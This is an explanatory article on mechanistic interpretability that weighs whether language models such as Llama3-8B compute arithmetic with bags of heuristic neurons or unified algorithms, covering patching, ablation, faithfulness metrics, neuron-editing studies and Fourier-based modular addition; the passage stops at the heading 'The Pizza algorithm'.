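# Bags of heuristics and unified algorithms in language model computation

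## What heuristics, algorithms and mechanisms are inside a language model

Language models answer many questions for which nobody wrote them a procedure. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal activity to work out how it computes these answers. Two kinds of explanation recur in their literature: unified algorithms and bags of heuristics. A unified algorithm is one procedure, with a short description, that produces the answer in the same way for every input in its domain, as column subtraction does on paper. A bag of heuristics is a collection of narrow rules, each of which raises the scores of certain answers when the input contains some pattern. The rules act in no particular order, and the sum of their contributions determines the answer.

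Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion parameters, correctly completes the prompt "226 - 68 =" with 158. It may have memorized this subtraction during training, it may run something like column subtraction, or it may combine a few dozen rough rules that happen to agree on 158. Each explanation fits this answer, but they imply different things about how the model handles other pairs of numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this prompt as its running example and reports that Llama3-8B gets 96% of subtractions right when both operands lie between 0 and 300. That score doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because a large enough bag of rules could reach 96%, and so could a sound procedure with one unreliable step.

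### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, units drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to about 1,000, so "226 - 68 =" is four tokens long and the network never receives the digits 2, 2 and 6 separately. Column subtraction, however, works on individual digits, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that splits numbers into single digits might compute differently.

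The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. Researchers call the vector at each token position the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Because the outputs add up, we can ask how much each component contributed to the final vector.

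Attention heads move information between positions. The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, here the "=" sign, so attention heads have to move any information the prediction requires about 226 and 68 to that position. In Llama3-8B, one head copies information to the "=" position from the first number, another from the minus sign, and another from the second number.

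The remaining work falls to the MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"), which process one position at a time. An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron has two vectors, a key and a value. The network multiplies the incoming stream $x$ by the key $k_i$, passes the result through a simple non-linear function $f$, and obtains the neuron's activation $a_i$. It then adds the value vector $v_i$ to the stream, scaled by that activation. Leaving out constant terms, the whole layer computes

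$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i\, v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

The key thus works as a pattern detector, and the value is what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present. Llama3 models compute the activation from two matrices instead of one, but the sum over value vectors is the same.

This reading of neurons goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 neurons, found the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as fragments that end in the word "substitutes", are about television shows, or end in the middle of a time range. The evidence about the neurons' value vectors was weaker. In the upper layers,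 the token that a neuron's value vector favoured most matched the actual next word of its strongest fragment in up to 3.5% of cases. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most value vectors still can't be read this directly. Because the method uses only the inputs that activate a neuron most, it also provides little evidence about what the neuron does at moderate activations, which account for much of the time it is active.

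They also measured how neurons combine, which bears directly on bags of heuristics. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The layer adds up its neurons' contributions, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the sum was not the top token of any single neuron.

After its last layer, the model converts the last position's vector in the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Each neuron adds a multiple of its value vector to the same stream, so researchers can calculate which logits the value vector would raise. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Its value vector raises the logits of numbers in that range.

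Researchers also use linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read some fact off the stream at a chosen layer and position. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes for the 1,000 possible answers and could read the correct result with high accuracy only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

### How to test what a component does

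The standard way to find out what the model uses is activation patching, which takes three runs. In the clean run, researchers feed the model the original prompt and store every activation. In the corrupt run, they feed it a variant that lacks the signal of interest. In the patch run, they repeat one of these prompts, replace one component's activation with its value from the other run, and let the rest of the computation proceed. For the subtraction example, the variant might be "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. If a researcher runs "226 - 68 =" with one attention head's output taken from the other prompt, and 158 loses probability while 38 gains it, that head carries something the answer depends on. Putting a corrupt activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. A null result doesn't prove that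 a head is unimportant, because when researchers disable an important head, other heads sometimes increase their contribution and hide the loss.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher can set the activation to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or replace it with its value from another prompt, in which case ablation and patching are the same operation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that averaging deletes only what varies between prompts, while zeroing also deletes what is constant. They show this on a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program, so the right answer was known. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The network needs this connection under zero ablation, but works perfectly well when researchers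 replace its value with one from another prompt.

A circuit is the subset of components that carries out a given task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance is left. They call that share faithfulness, and Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

$$F = \frac{S(\text{circuit}) - S(\text{nothing})}{S(\text{model}) - S(\text{nothing})},$$

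where $S$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $S(\text{model})$ comes from the intact model and $S(\text{nothing})$ from a model with every component ablated. Suppose the intact model answers correctly, so that the correct token has the highest logit and $S(\text{model}) = 1$. With everything ablated, the correct token scores 8 and the top token 20, which gives 0.4. With only the circuit intact, the correct token scores 19.4 and the top token 20, which gives 0.97. Then $F = (0.97 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.95$.

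In this invented example, a value of 0.97 means that another token has a higher logit than the correct one, so the circuit on its own would give the wrong answer despite a faithfulness of 0.95. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B has an average faithfulness of 0.96. That figure is high, but it is a share of a normalised logit, not the percentage of prompts the circuit gets right.

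Average scores can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues re-examined the best-studied circuit in the literature, which the small model GPT-2 uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. With other defensible ablation methods, the score rose above 100% or fell below zero. Even when the method was held fixed, the circuit matched the model on average but differed greatly from it on many individual prompts.

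A circuit, which is a list of parts and connections, also differs from a mechanism, which is the causal process by which those parts turn an input into an output. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five models a simple copying task (after A B C D … A B C, the model must produce D) and varied only how common the words were. Their search algorithm returned 75 circuits that looked different for common and rare words. Yet the connections specific to one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So two different circuits may describe the same mechanism. The researchers limit this result to connections between whole components and leave open whether finer differences exist inside those components.

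### A table, a bag of heuristics and an algorithm

A network could subtract correctly by memorising a table of answers. For operands from 0 to 300 with no negative results, the table would have 45,451 entries, few enough that a model with billions of parameters might well store them all. The table would not provide answers for any pairs it leaves out.

In a bag of heuristics, each rule applies to many inputs. The table below illustrates this with invented scores, and none of its three rules is specific to 158.

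| Candidate answer | Result between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Last digit is 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 168 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 152 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 258 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The model answers correctly because the rules overlap on the correct number. If one of them doesn't activate, or activates too weakly, the model can output a neighbouring number instead.

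Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) give the clearest formal definition of a single heuristic, in an appendix to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They define a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. If $g$ is the correct rule and $f$ is a rule based on a simple cue, then $f$ is a heuristic when $f(x) \neq g(x)$ for at least one input $x$. They write a combination of heuristics as a weighted sum of cues, $A(x) = \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x)$.

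The inequality alone is a weak condition. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 242 for 226 − 68. This method meets the condition, even though it is a single procedure with a short description. The inequality therefore has to be combined with the requirement of a simple cue, one that uses only part of the relevant information.

Two rules that are each heuristics under this definition can also add up to an exact rule. For example, when deciding whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer, a rule that compares only the numerals picks 110 cm, and a rule that compares only the units picks 1.2 m. Each rule goes wrong on some pairs, so each is a heuristic. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the numerals contribute 1.96 towards 110 cm and the units contribute 2 towards 1.2 m, so the sum correctly picks 1.2 m by 0.04. With equal weights, this sum gives the correct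 answer for every pair of lengths, because adding the logarithms is equivalent to converting the lengths to a common unit. "Heuristic" and "algorithm" may therefore describe the same computation at different scales. Sasaki and colleagues caution that a weighted sum that explains a model's preferences does not uniquely identify the mechanism that produced them.

A unified algorithm and a bag of heuristics differ in how far the mechanism stays the same when the input changes. An invariant mechanism works the same way across inputs, and a unified algorithm is invariant over its whole domain. In a bag of heuristics, each rule may stay the same while the set of active rules changes from one prompt to the next.

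*Tropical Attention* (2025), a paper on teaching networks to run algorithms, calls success on new values the clearest evidence that a model has learned a rule rather than a lookup table. Such success does seem to be good evidence against a lookup table, but it doesn't distinguish a bag of heuristics from a unified algorithm, because a heuristic about last digits also applies to pairs of numbers that never occurred in training.

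### New to the model, or new to the explanation

"Out of distribution" describes inputs that differ systematically from a reference set, and it has two uses that are easy to confuse. In machine learning, the reference set is usually the training data. *Tropical Attention* defines a model as generalising out of distribution if its expected error on a different distribution stays comparable to its error on the training distribution.

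An explanation has its own reference set, the prompts on which researchers found and tested it. Nikankin and colleagues searched for their circuit with 100 prompts per operation and evaluated it on another 100, with operands no larger than 300 in their main experiments. The prompt "412 - 95 =" is therefore outside the explanation's reference set, though numbers of that size were almost certainly common in Llama3's training text. A prompt can also be inside an explanation's reference set but unlike ordinary text. The circuits from the copying experiment of Bayat Makou and colleagues describe how a model handles strings of random words, which hardly resemble ordinary writing.

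Most methods for finding circuits do not test them on this second kind of novelty. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, observes that these methods implicitly assume a fixed data distribution. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares circuits checked on sampled inputs with circuits mathematically verified over a whole region around those inputs. The verified circuits held throughout the region, as verification guarantees. The sampled circuits held substantially less often, although they were similar in size.

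*Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further and argues that a circuit cannot be expected to transfer to inputs from a different distribution if it changes when researchers edit the examples used to find it. The copying experiment is evidence against a claim this strong, because its circuits changed with the examples and still transferred. A circuit that changes with the examples gives researchers a reason to test the explanation on new inputs, but the explanation may still hold.

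Claims that an explanation predicts a model's behavior are about inputs that weren't used to develop the explanation. Once researchers have run a model on a set of prompts, they know what it does on them and can guess without interpretability that it will behave similarly on similar prompts. Understanding the model's internals improves that guess only if the mechanism they found on the tested prompts also operates on the untested ones.

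## How collections of heuristic neurons do arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) make the most detailed argument that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. They identified the few thousand neurons in Llama3-8B that matter most for each operation, sorted them by the numerical patterns that activate them, and switched off groups of them to see which answers changed. They repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They did not give any of the four models extra training on arithmetic.

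The four models differ greatly in how well they calculate. With both operands between 0 and 300, they answer these shares of prompts correctly:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The older models' division scores overstate their ability, because the task is whole-number division with the remainder dropped, and half of the permitted prompts have the answer 0. The evidence about how a model calculates well therefore comes mainly from the two Llama models.

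### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

Every prompt had the same four-token form as "226 - 68 =". The researchers included no worked examples, to keep components unrelated to calculation out of the circuit, and used only prompts that the model answers correctly.

To find the circuit, they paired each prompt with a random other one and patched in the output of one MLP layer or attention head at a time. For "226 - 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", the two answers are 158 and 38. If $p$ is the probability of an answer before patching and $q$ the probability afterwards, the effect of the component is

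$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1.$$

Suppose that patching one layer halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and triples the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The first fraction is 3, the second is 2, and the effect is 1.5. Because the formula uses relative changes, a tiny change in the probability of an unlikely answer can greatly increase the effect. The researchers repeated the measurement with logits instead of probabilities, and the same components had the largest effects.

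The MLP layers had much larger effects than the attention heads. Six heads were enough for three of the operations, with a circuit faithfulness of 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division. Multiplication needed 20 heads and reached only 0.90. These four figures average about 0.95, slightly below the overall 0.96 that Nikankin and colleagues report.

The circuit for every operation includes the three heads that copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign. When the researchers removed any information that these tokens had received from earlier positions, the circuit performed as well as before. So the head that reads from the position of 68 passes on information about 68 but not about 226 or the minus sign, and the circuit first combines the two numbers at the equals sign. This agrees with the results from linear probes, which could recover the answer only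 there and only from layer 16 onwards.

Before the model combines the numbers, the first MLP layer adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons activates for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Later layers could use such features to work out properties of the result.

The researchers next patched individual neurons in the last 16 layers, starting at layer 16, and found that very few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. This leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation, although they still depend on the attention heads and earlier layers that supply their input. On average, the neurons that two operations share make up only 54% of the neurons in the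 two sets combined, so the researchers analysed each operation separately.

### Sorting neurons by what activates them

For each important neuron, the researchers drew a heat map with one operand on each axis and the neuron's activation as the colour. Many maps showed stripes, bands or grids that a person could describe in a few words. The researchers used these patterns to define five types of heuristic.

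| Type | When the neuron activates | Example in Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in some interval | Subtractions with results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number leaves a certain remainder | Additions with operands that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number has certain digits in certain places | Additions whose result has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | Subtractions of a number from itself |
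| Multiple results | The answer belongs to a set of two to four values | Divisions with the answer 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

The range, modulo and digit rules can apply to an operand or the result. The researchers call a heuristic direct if the neuron's value vector raises the logits of suitable answers. For example, one multiplication neuron in layer 30 activates on multiples of 13, and the ten numbers whose logits its value vector raises most, such as 585, 936 and 546, are all multiples of 13.

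An indirect heuristic responds to one operand and doesn't promote suitable answers itself. For example, one neuron in layer 16 activates when an operand in an addition is below 100. The numbers its value vector favours most are 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection with small operands. The researchers interpret such neurons as providing features for later layers.

A matching test assigns these categories to thousands of neurons. For example, the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180" holds for 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions with operands up to 300 and no negative result. The test ranks all prompts by how strongly the neuron responds and takes the top 4,216. If at least 60% of these (2,530 prompts) satisfy the rule, the neuron receives the label. For an indirect heuristic, the ranking uses the neuron's activation. For a direct one, it uses the activation multiplied by the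 logit that the value vector gives to the correct answer, so a prompt ranks high only if the neuron is active and its value vector promotes the correct answer.

To choose the 60% threshold, the researchers estimated by hand how many labels were wrong at different thresholds. The 60% threshold is strict for narrow rules and lax for broad ones. A neuron unrelated to the range rule would reach an overlap of about 9%, because 9% of subtractions satisfy that rule. But half of all subtractions satisfy the rule "the first number is even", so an unrelated neuron would reach about 50%.

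In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation passed the test for at least one heuristic. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the heat maps of the others. A label may also fit only roughly. For example, an addition neuron in layer 31 has the labels "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "tens digit of the result is 5", but the ten numbers it favours most are 250 to 259.

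Later attempts to label neurons gave mixed results. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used the same test and threshold on Llama3-8B and two smaller Llama models, but included only neurons that also matter for word problems and code. In Llama3-8B, the test labelled all 733 multiplication neurons, 761 of 803 subtraction neurons, 594 of 784 addition neurons and 424 of 768 division neurons. The labelled addition neurons had about 2,300 labels in total, roughly four each. The study thus reproduces the high figure for multiplication and subtraction, but almost half of the division neurons fit none of the categories.

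Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, obtained a much lower figure. Of the 320 neurons with the largest effect on addition in Llama3-8B, only 66 passed their test for rules about a single digit of the result. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Du and colleagues left out ranges, remainders and all rules about operands. Still, the result shows how strongly the share of explained neurons depends on the categories researchers test for. Du and colleagues also suspect that looking only at the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly misses much of what it does.

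### How overlapping rules select 158

Rules this coarse can produce an exact answer when combined. For "226 - 68 =", a rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for results that end in 8 reduces these to 158, 168 and 178. A second range rule, for results from 130 to 160, then leaves only 158.

Each neuron raises some logits, and the model answers with the number whose total is highest, rather than eliminating candidates one after another. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three rules adds 1 to the logit of every number it covers. Then 158 scores 3. The four numbers that end in 8 and lie in only one of the two ranges (138, 148, 168 and 178) score 2, as do the ten other numbers from 150 to 160, which lie in both ranges. If the neuron for the last digit now activates at a tenth of its usual strength, 158 scores 2.1, while those ten numbers still score 2. All three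 rules still apply, but a small contribution from some other neuron could now make the model answer 157.

Real contributions are less tidy than in this example. A multiplication neuron labelled "result from 150 to 180" favours 170, 162 and 171, but 17, 16 and 785 are also among the ten numbers it favours most. The model depends on many neurons whose errors fall on different numbers, so the errors don't add up on the same wrong answer.

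### Switching heuristic neurons off

A neuron's label describes when it is active. Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether neurons contribute to the answer as their labels suggest.

In the first experiment, they removed one heuristic at a time by setting every neuron labeled with it to zero. They tested each removal on 100 prompts to which the heuristic applies and 100 to which it doesn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. Accuracy on the prompts to which the heuristic applies dropped by 29 percentage points on average, from 95% before the ablation. For most heuristics, accuracy on the other prompts dropped less.

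After accuracy fell by 29 points, the model still answered about two thirds of these prompts correctly. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons stay inactive on prompts that their label covers, so removing them makes no difference there. Several heuristics also support each answer, so the remaining ones are often enough. We would expect this overlap in a bag of heuristics, but another kind of backup mechanism would produce the same result.

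In the second experiment, the researchers started from a prompt, listed the heuristics that apply to its operands and correct result, and removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose heuristics do not apply. Removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more in all four models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage the researchers examined.

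This is good evidence that the labels identify the neurons behind a particular answer, but weaker evidence for a bag of heuristics rather than some other mechanism. The researchers used the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove, and many of these neurons raise that answer's logit. Removing them would do damage under any mechanism in which they help write the output.

Naganna and colleagues ran similar tests on their three Llama models, replacing activations with averages instead of zeros. Removing the neurons they had identified quickly reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. In the later layers, keeping only about 100 to 500 of the identified neurons per layer was enough to bring addition and subtraction close to the full model's performance. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. The basic result therefore doesn't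 depend on the choice between zeros and averages, or on one set of prompts.

### Why the model sometimes gets it wrong

Llama3-8B makes mistakes in every operation, and a bag of heuristics could fail in two ways. Too few heuristics might apply to a prompt, or enough might apply but with neurons that activate too weakly or give too little support to the correct number.

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. They then added up all heuristic neurons' contributions to the logit of the correct answer, accounting for both their activations and their value vectors. This total was slightly higher for the prompts that the model got right. They conclude that the model fails because its heuristics promote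 the correct answer too weakly, not because it lacks heuristics.

The first result is more informative because it went against a natural guess. The second is close to what we would expect, because if these neurons write the answer, the correct token will usually receive less support when the model gets the answer wrong. The comparison also covers only the correct token. The model errs when some other number has a higher logit, so a full explanation of a mistake would have to show which neurons supported that number. With only 100 prompts and a small average difference, the analysis can't predict which subtractions Llama3-8B will get wrong, or what it will answer instead.

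### Editing neurons to produce a chosen digit

Du and colleagues tried to change a model's answers to ones they had chosen in advance. This is harder than ablation, which can only make an answer wrong. They used additions with operands and results between 0 and 999, a wider range than in the earlier experiments. Setting their 320 selected neurons in Llama3-8B to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero gave 92.1%.

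A small group of neurons can be important even within a single layer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), researchers set all but 28 neurons in layer 18 of the related model Llama-3.1-8B to zero, keeping only those they had linked to addition. Accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%, with more errors on larger numbers. They left the other layers intact, so the 28 neurons did not do the addition alone.

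Because the matching test had labelled so few of their neurons, Du and colleagues ranked them in another way. They trained a linear classifier to predict a digit of the result from the activations of all 320 neurons, and it was over 90% accurate. They then used the classifier's weights to identify which neurons carried the most information about each digit.

To change the answer to "120+16=" from 136 to 137, researchers set the 50 neurons most important for a final 6 to zero, and set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their average activation on prompts whose results end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this kind of edit produced the intended last digit in 81.4% of cases and the intended tens digit in 68.1%. For the hundreds digit, it worked in only 39.0% of cases, even with 100 neurons.

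These results are stronger evidence than the ablations, because the researchers predicted a specific new answer and usually got it. They also show that part of an answer can change while the rest of the calculation continues. The edit corrected 213 of the 388 additions in which the model had got the last digit wrong. The researchers had to know the right digit beforehand, so the edit isn't a way to make the model more accurate in use.

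The method worked less well in other models and for subtraction. The average success rate for the last digit was 49.4% in the smaller Llama3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama3-70B. For subtraction in Llama3-8B, the success rate was only 61.4%, even when the researchers used 640 neurons and edited the top 150. They suspect that subtraction may need a different set of heuristics.

Success also depended on both the original digit and its replacement. Changing a final 0 to 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, but changing it to 4 worked in only 29.9%. In general, changes between neighbouring digits succeeded more often than changes by 4 or 5. There would be no obvious reason for this if the model used ten unrelated rules for the ten final digits. Du and colleagues suggest that the model may represent numbers in a form that places neighbouring digits close together, such as a helix, but they did not test this.

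### Do these experiments rule out an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use neither robust algorithms nor memorization for arithmetic. On their project page, they add that the results across training make another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely". The experiments show convincingly that neurons with simple activation patterns help produce the answer, but they are much weaker evidence that the models use no algorithm.

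Many algorithms would need heuristic neurons. Llama3-8B has to output 158 as a single token. Even if it calculated each digit in an orderly way, it would still have to combine the digits by raising the logits of all numbers that begin with 1, all with 5 in the middle and all that end in 8. Neurons that do this would pass the matching test as digit-pattern heuristics, and removing them would harm the same prompts as before.

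Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for this kind of order by searching for groups of neurons that respond to the calculation in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. They then ran "347 + 231 =", whose answer is 578, and replaced the activations of the units group with those from "261 + 512 =", whose answer is 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

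In Llama3-8B, swapping the units group produced exactly the expected mixture in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. These rates were roughly half as high in Llama3-70B. The groups are also very large. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of them. But when an edit changed the answer, it mostly changed the intended digit, which indicates that the model handles the columns separately to a considerable degree.

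Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some of the heuristics may be fragments of these groups. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. Both rules make sense as parts of a column-by-column calculation, because the last digit alone determines whether a number is even and the first digit determines whether a three-digit number is between 900 and 999.

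Other neurons can't belong to a single column. One is the multiplication neuron in layer 30, because whether a number is a multiple of 13 depends on all its digits. Baeumel and colleagues studied only addition and subtraction, but the same problem arises there. In the earlier study, a subtraction neuron in layer 29 is labelled "multiple of 8", and the ten numbers it favours most are all multiples of 16.

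The column groups also don't handle the carry in column addition. In one test, the researchers again started from 347 + 231, but replaced the units group's activations with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the units group also passed on the carry, the answer should change from 578 to 582. The edit mostly favoured 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. Some other part of the model must therefore handle carries, but the study doesn't identify it. Its main experiments used only three-digit problems without carries or borrowing, which excludes "226 - 68 =" because 68 has two digits and the subtraction requires borrowing.

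Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for patterns that people can recognise, and that the model may use other abstractions. They also tested one neuron at a time, so they could have missed a procedure spread over many neurons even if they had labelled every neuron. Similarly, a list of what each transistor in a computer responds to would not reveal the program it is running. Nikankin and colleagues did not directly test whether the order of the heuristics matters. They interpret indirect heuristics as supplying features for later layers, which suggests at least some division into steps.

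The conclusion is also limited because they looked for the circuit and measured its faithfulness only on prompts that the model answers correctly. A bag of heuristics and an algorithm with one unreliable step should agree on most of those prompts, and they are more likely to differ in their mistakes. A more demanding test would check whether the circuit on its own reproduces the model's particular wrong answers. The evidence from training comes from Pythia-6.9B, which gets 4% of subtractions right, and a model this weak may lack a procedure that stronger models have.

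It is also uncertain how far the findings extend to models that split numbers into single digits. Given "347 + 231 =", such a model outputs 5 first and the other digits afterwards, so it never has to find the whole number at once. In one such model, Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit at the equals sign, a group for the tens digit that shrinks sharply after layer 31, and none for the units digit. They suggest that the tens group may check whether a carry will affect the hundreds digit. These results show that the division of labour found in Llama3-8B partly reflects how Llama's tokens work, though they don't show that Gemma uses an algorithm.

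Research on multiplication gives some support to the original conclusion. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, found that models learning multiplication first pick up shortcuts that depend on few input tokens, and only later more complex patterns. They too conclude that the models do not learn the algorithm for multiplication. But multiplication may be a poor guide to addition, because it is the operation on which Llama3-8B is least accurate and for which it needs the most attention heads.

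When the model computes 226 − 68, a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 responds to the approximate difference between the two operands. If the residual stream contained both numbers as simple quantities, the neuron could get this information from a weighted sum, with a positive weight for 226 and a negative one for 68. No such sum would be enough to detect that the result ends in 8. For that, earlier layers must represent the numbers in a form that repeats every ten steps, and some part of the network must combine the two repeating patterns into one for the result. The heuristics describe which results activate a neuron, but they don't explain how the network combines these patterns.

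## How a network can add by rotating representations of numbers

A network can represent numbers as angles, which repeat after every full turn, and combine two numbers by adding their angles. For example, a clock hand that points at 10 has turned 300° from the top, and three more hours turn it another 90°. The total is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, so the hand points at 1. Researchers have found this kind of computation in small networks trained only to add, and evidence of it in language models.

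### Adding with sines and cosines

The small networks do modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed modulus, as hours do at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those, then learned to answer nearly all the others. The researchers then worked out from its weights how it did the addition.

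The network first turns each number $a$ into points on several circles, with coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features. Adding 1 to $a$ moves the point on the circle for $k$ by $k/113$ of a full turn. This network relied on the circles for $k = 14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Its attention and MLP layers then combine the points for $a$ and $b$ according to the angle-addition identities. With $\theta = w_k a$ for the angle of the first number and $\varphi = w_k b$ for the angle of the second, these are

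$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi + \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi.$$

The right-hand sides contain only products and sums of coordinates that the network already has. The left-hand sides are the coordinates of $a+b$. Finally, the output weights compare this point with every candidate answer $c$ and add up the results, each with a weight $\alpha_k$:

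$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer, but at any single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. For $k = 14$, a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost exactly one turn. For $k = 35$, the same candidate scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the candidate's total is about 1.4, while the correct answer's is 5.

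The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula explains 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt the network's performance, while removing everything except the five reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas left accuracy unchanged. But this network has one layer and performs one task, so researchers can't expect evidence this clear in a language model.

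An unsuitable analysis can miss such an algorithm. Earlier researchers studied networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime and found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the confusion to their method of analysis, which suited addition. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed base, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The paper analyses the network in terms of these exponents and finds a few clean frequencies, with neurons grouped neatly around them.

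### A worked sum: 37 + 48

The same method works for ordinary two-digit addition with periods that suit decimal numbers. With period $T$, the number $a$ has the angle $360° \times a/T$, minus any full turns.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 48 | Sum, minus full turns | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
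| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Its last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | Its last two digits are 85 |

No step carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the angle with period 100 represents both digits at once.

This angle would be enough if the network could measure it perfectly, but 84 and 86 lie only 3.6° away, and their cosine scores of 0.998 are almost as high as 85's. The shorter periods separate these neighbours much better, and with period 2 they lie on the opposite side of the circle from 85. If we add the four cosines with equal weights, 85 scores 4 and its two neighbours score 1.1 each. The next highest scores are 3.8, for 75 and 95, which differ from 85 only on the largest circle. A noisy version of this procedure should therefore often be wrong by exactly 10. The procedure also can't distinguish 85 from 185, which has the same four angles, so the network needs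 some other indication of size.

### The Pizza algorithm

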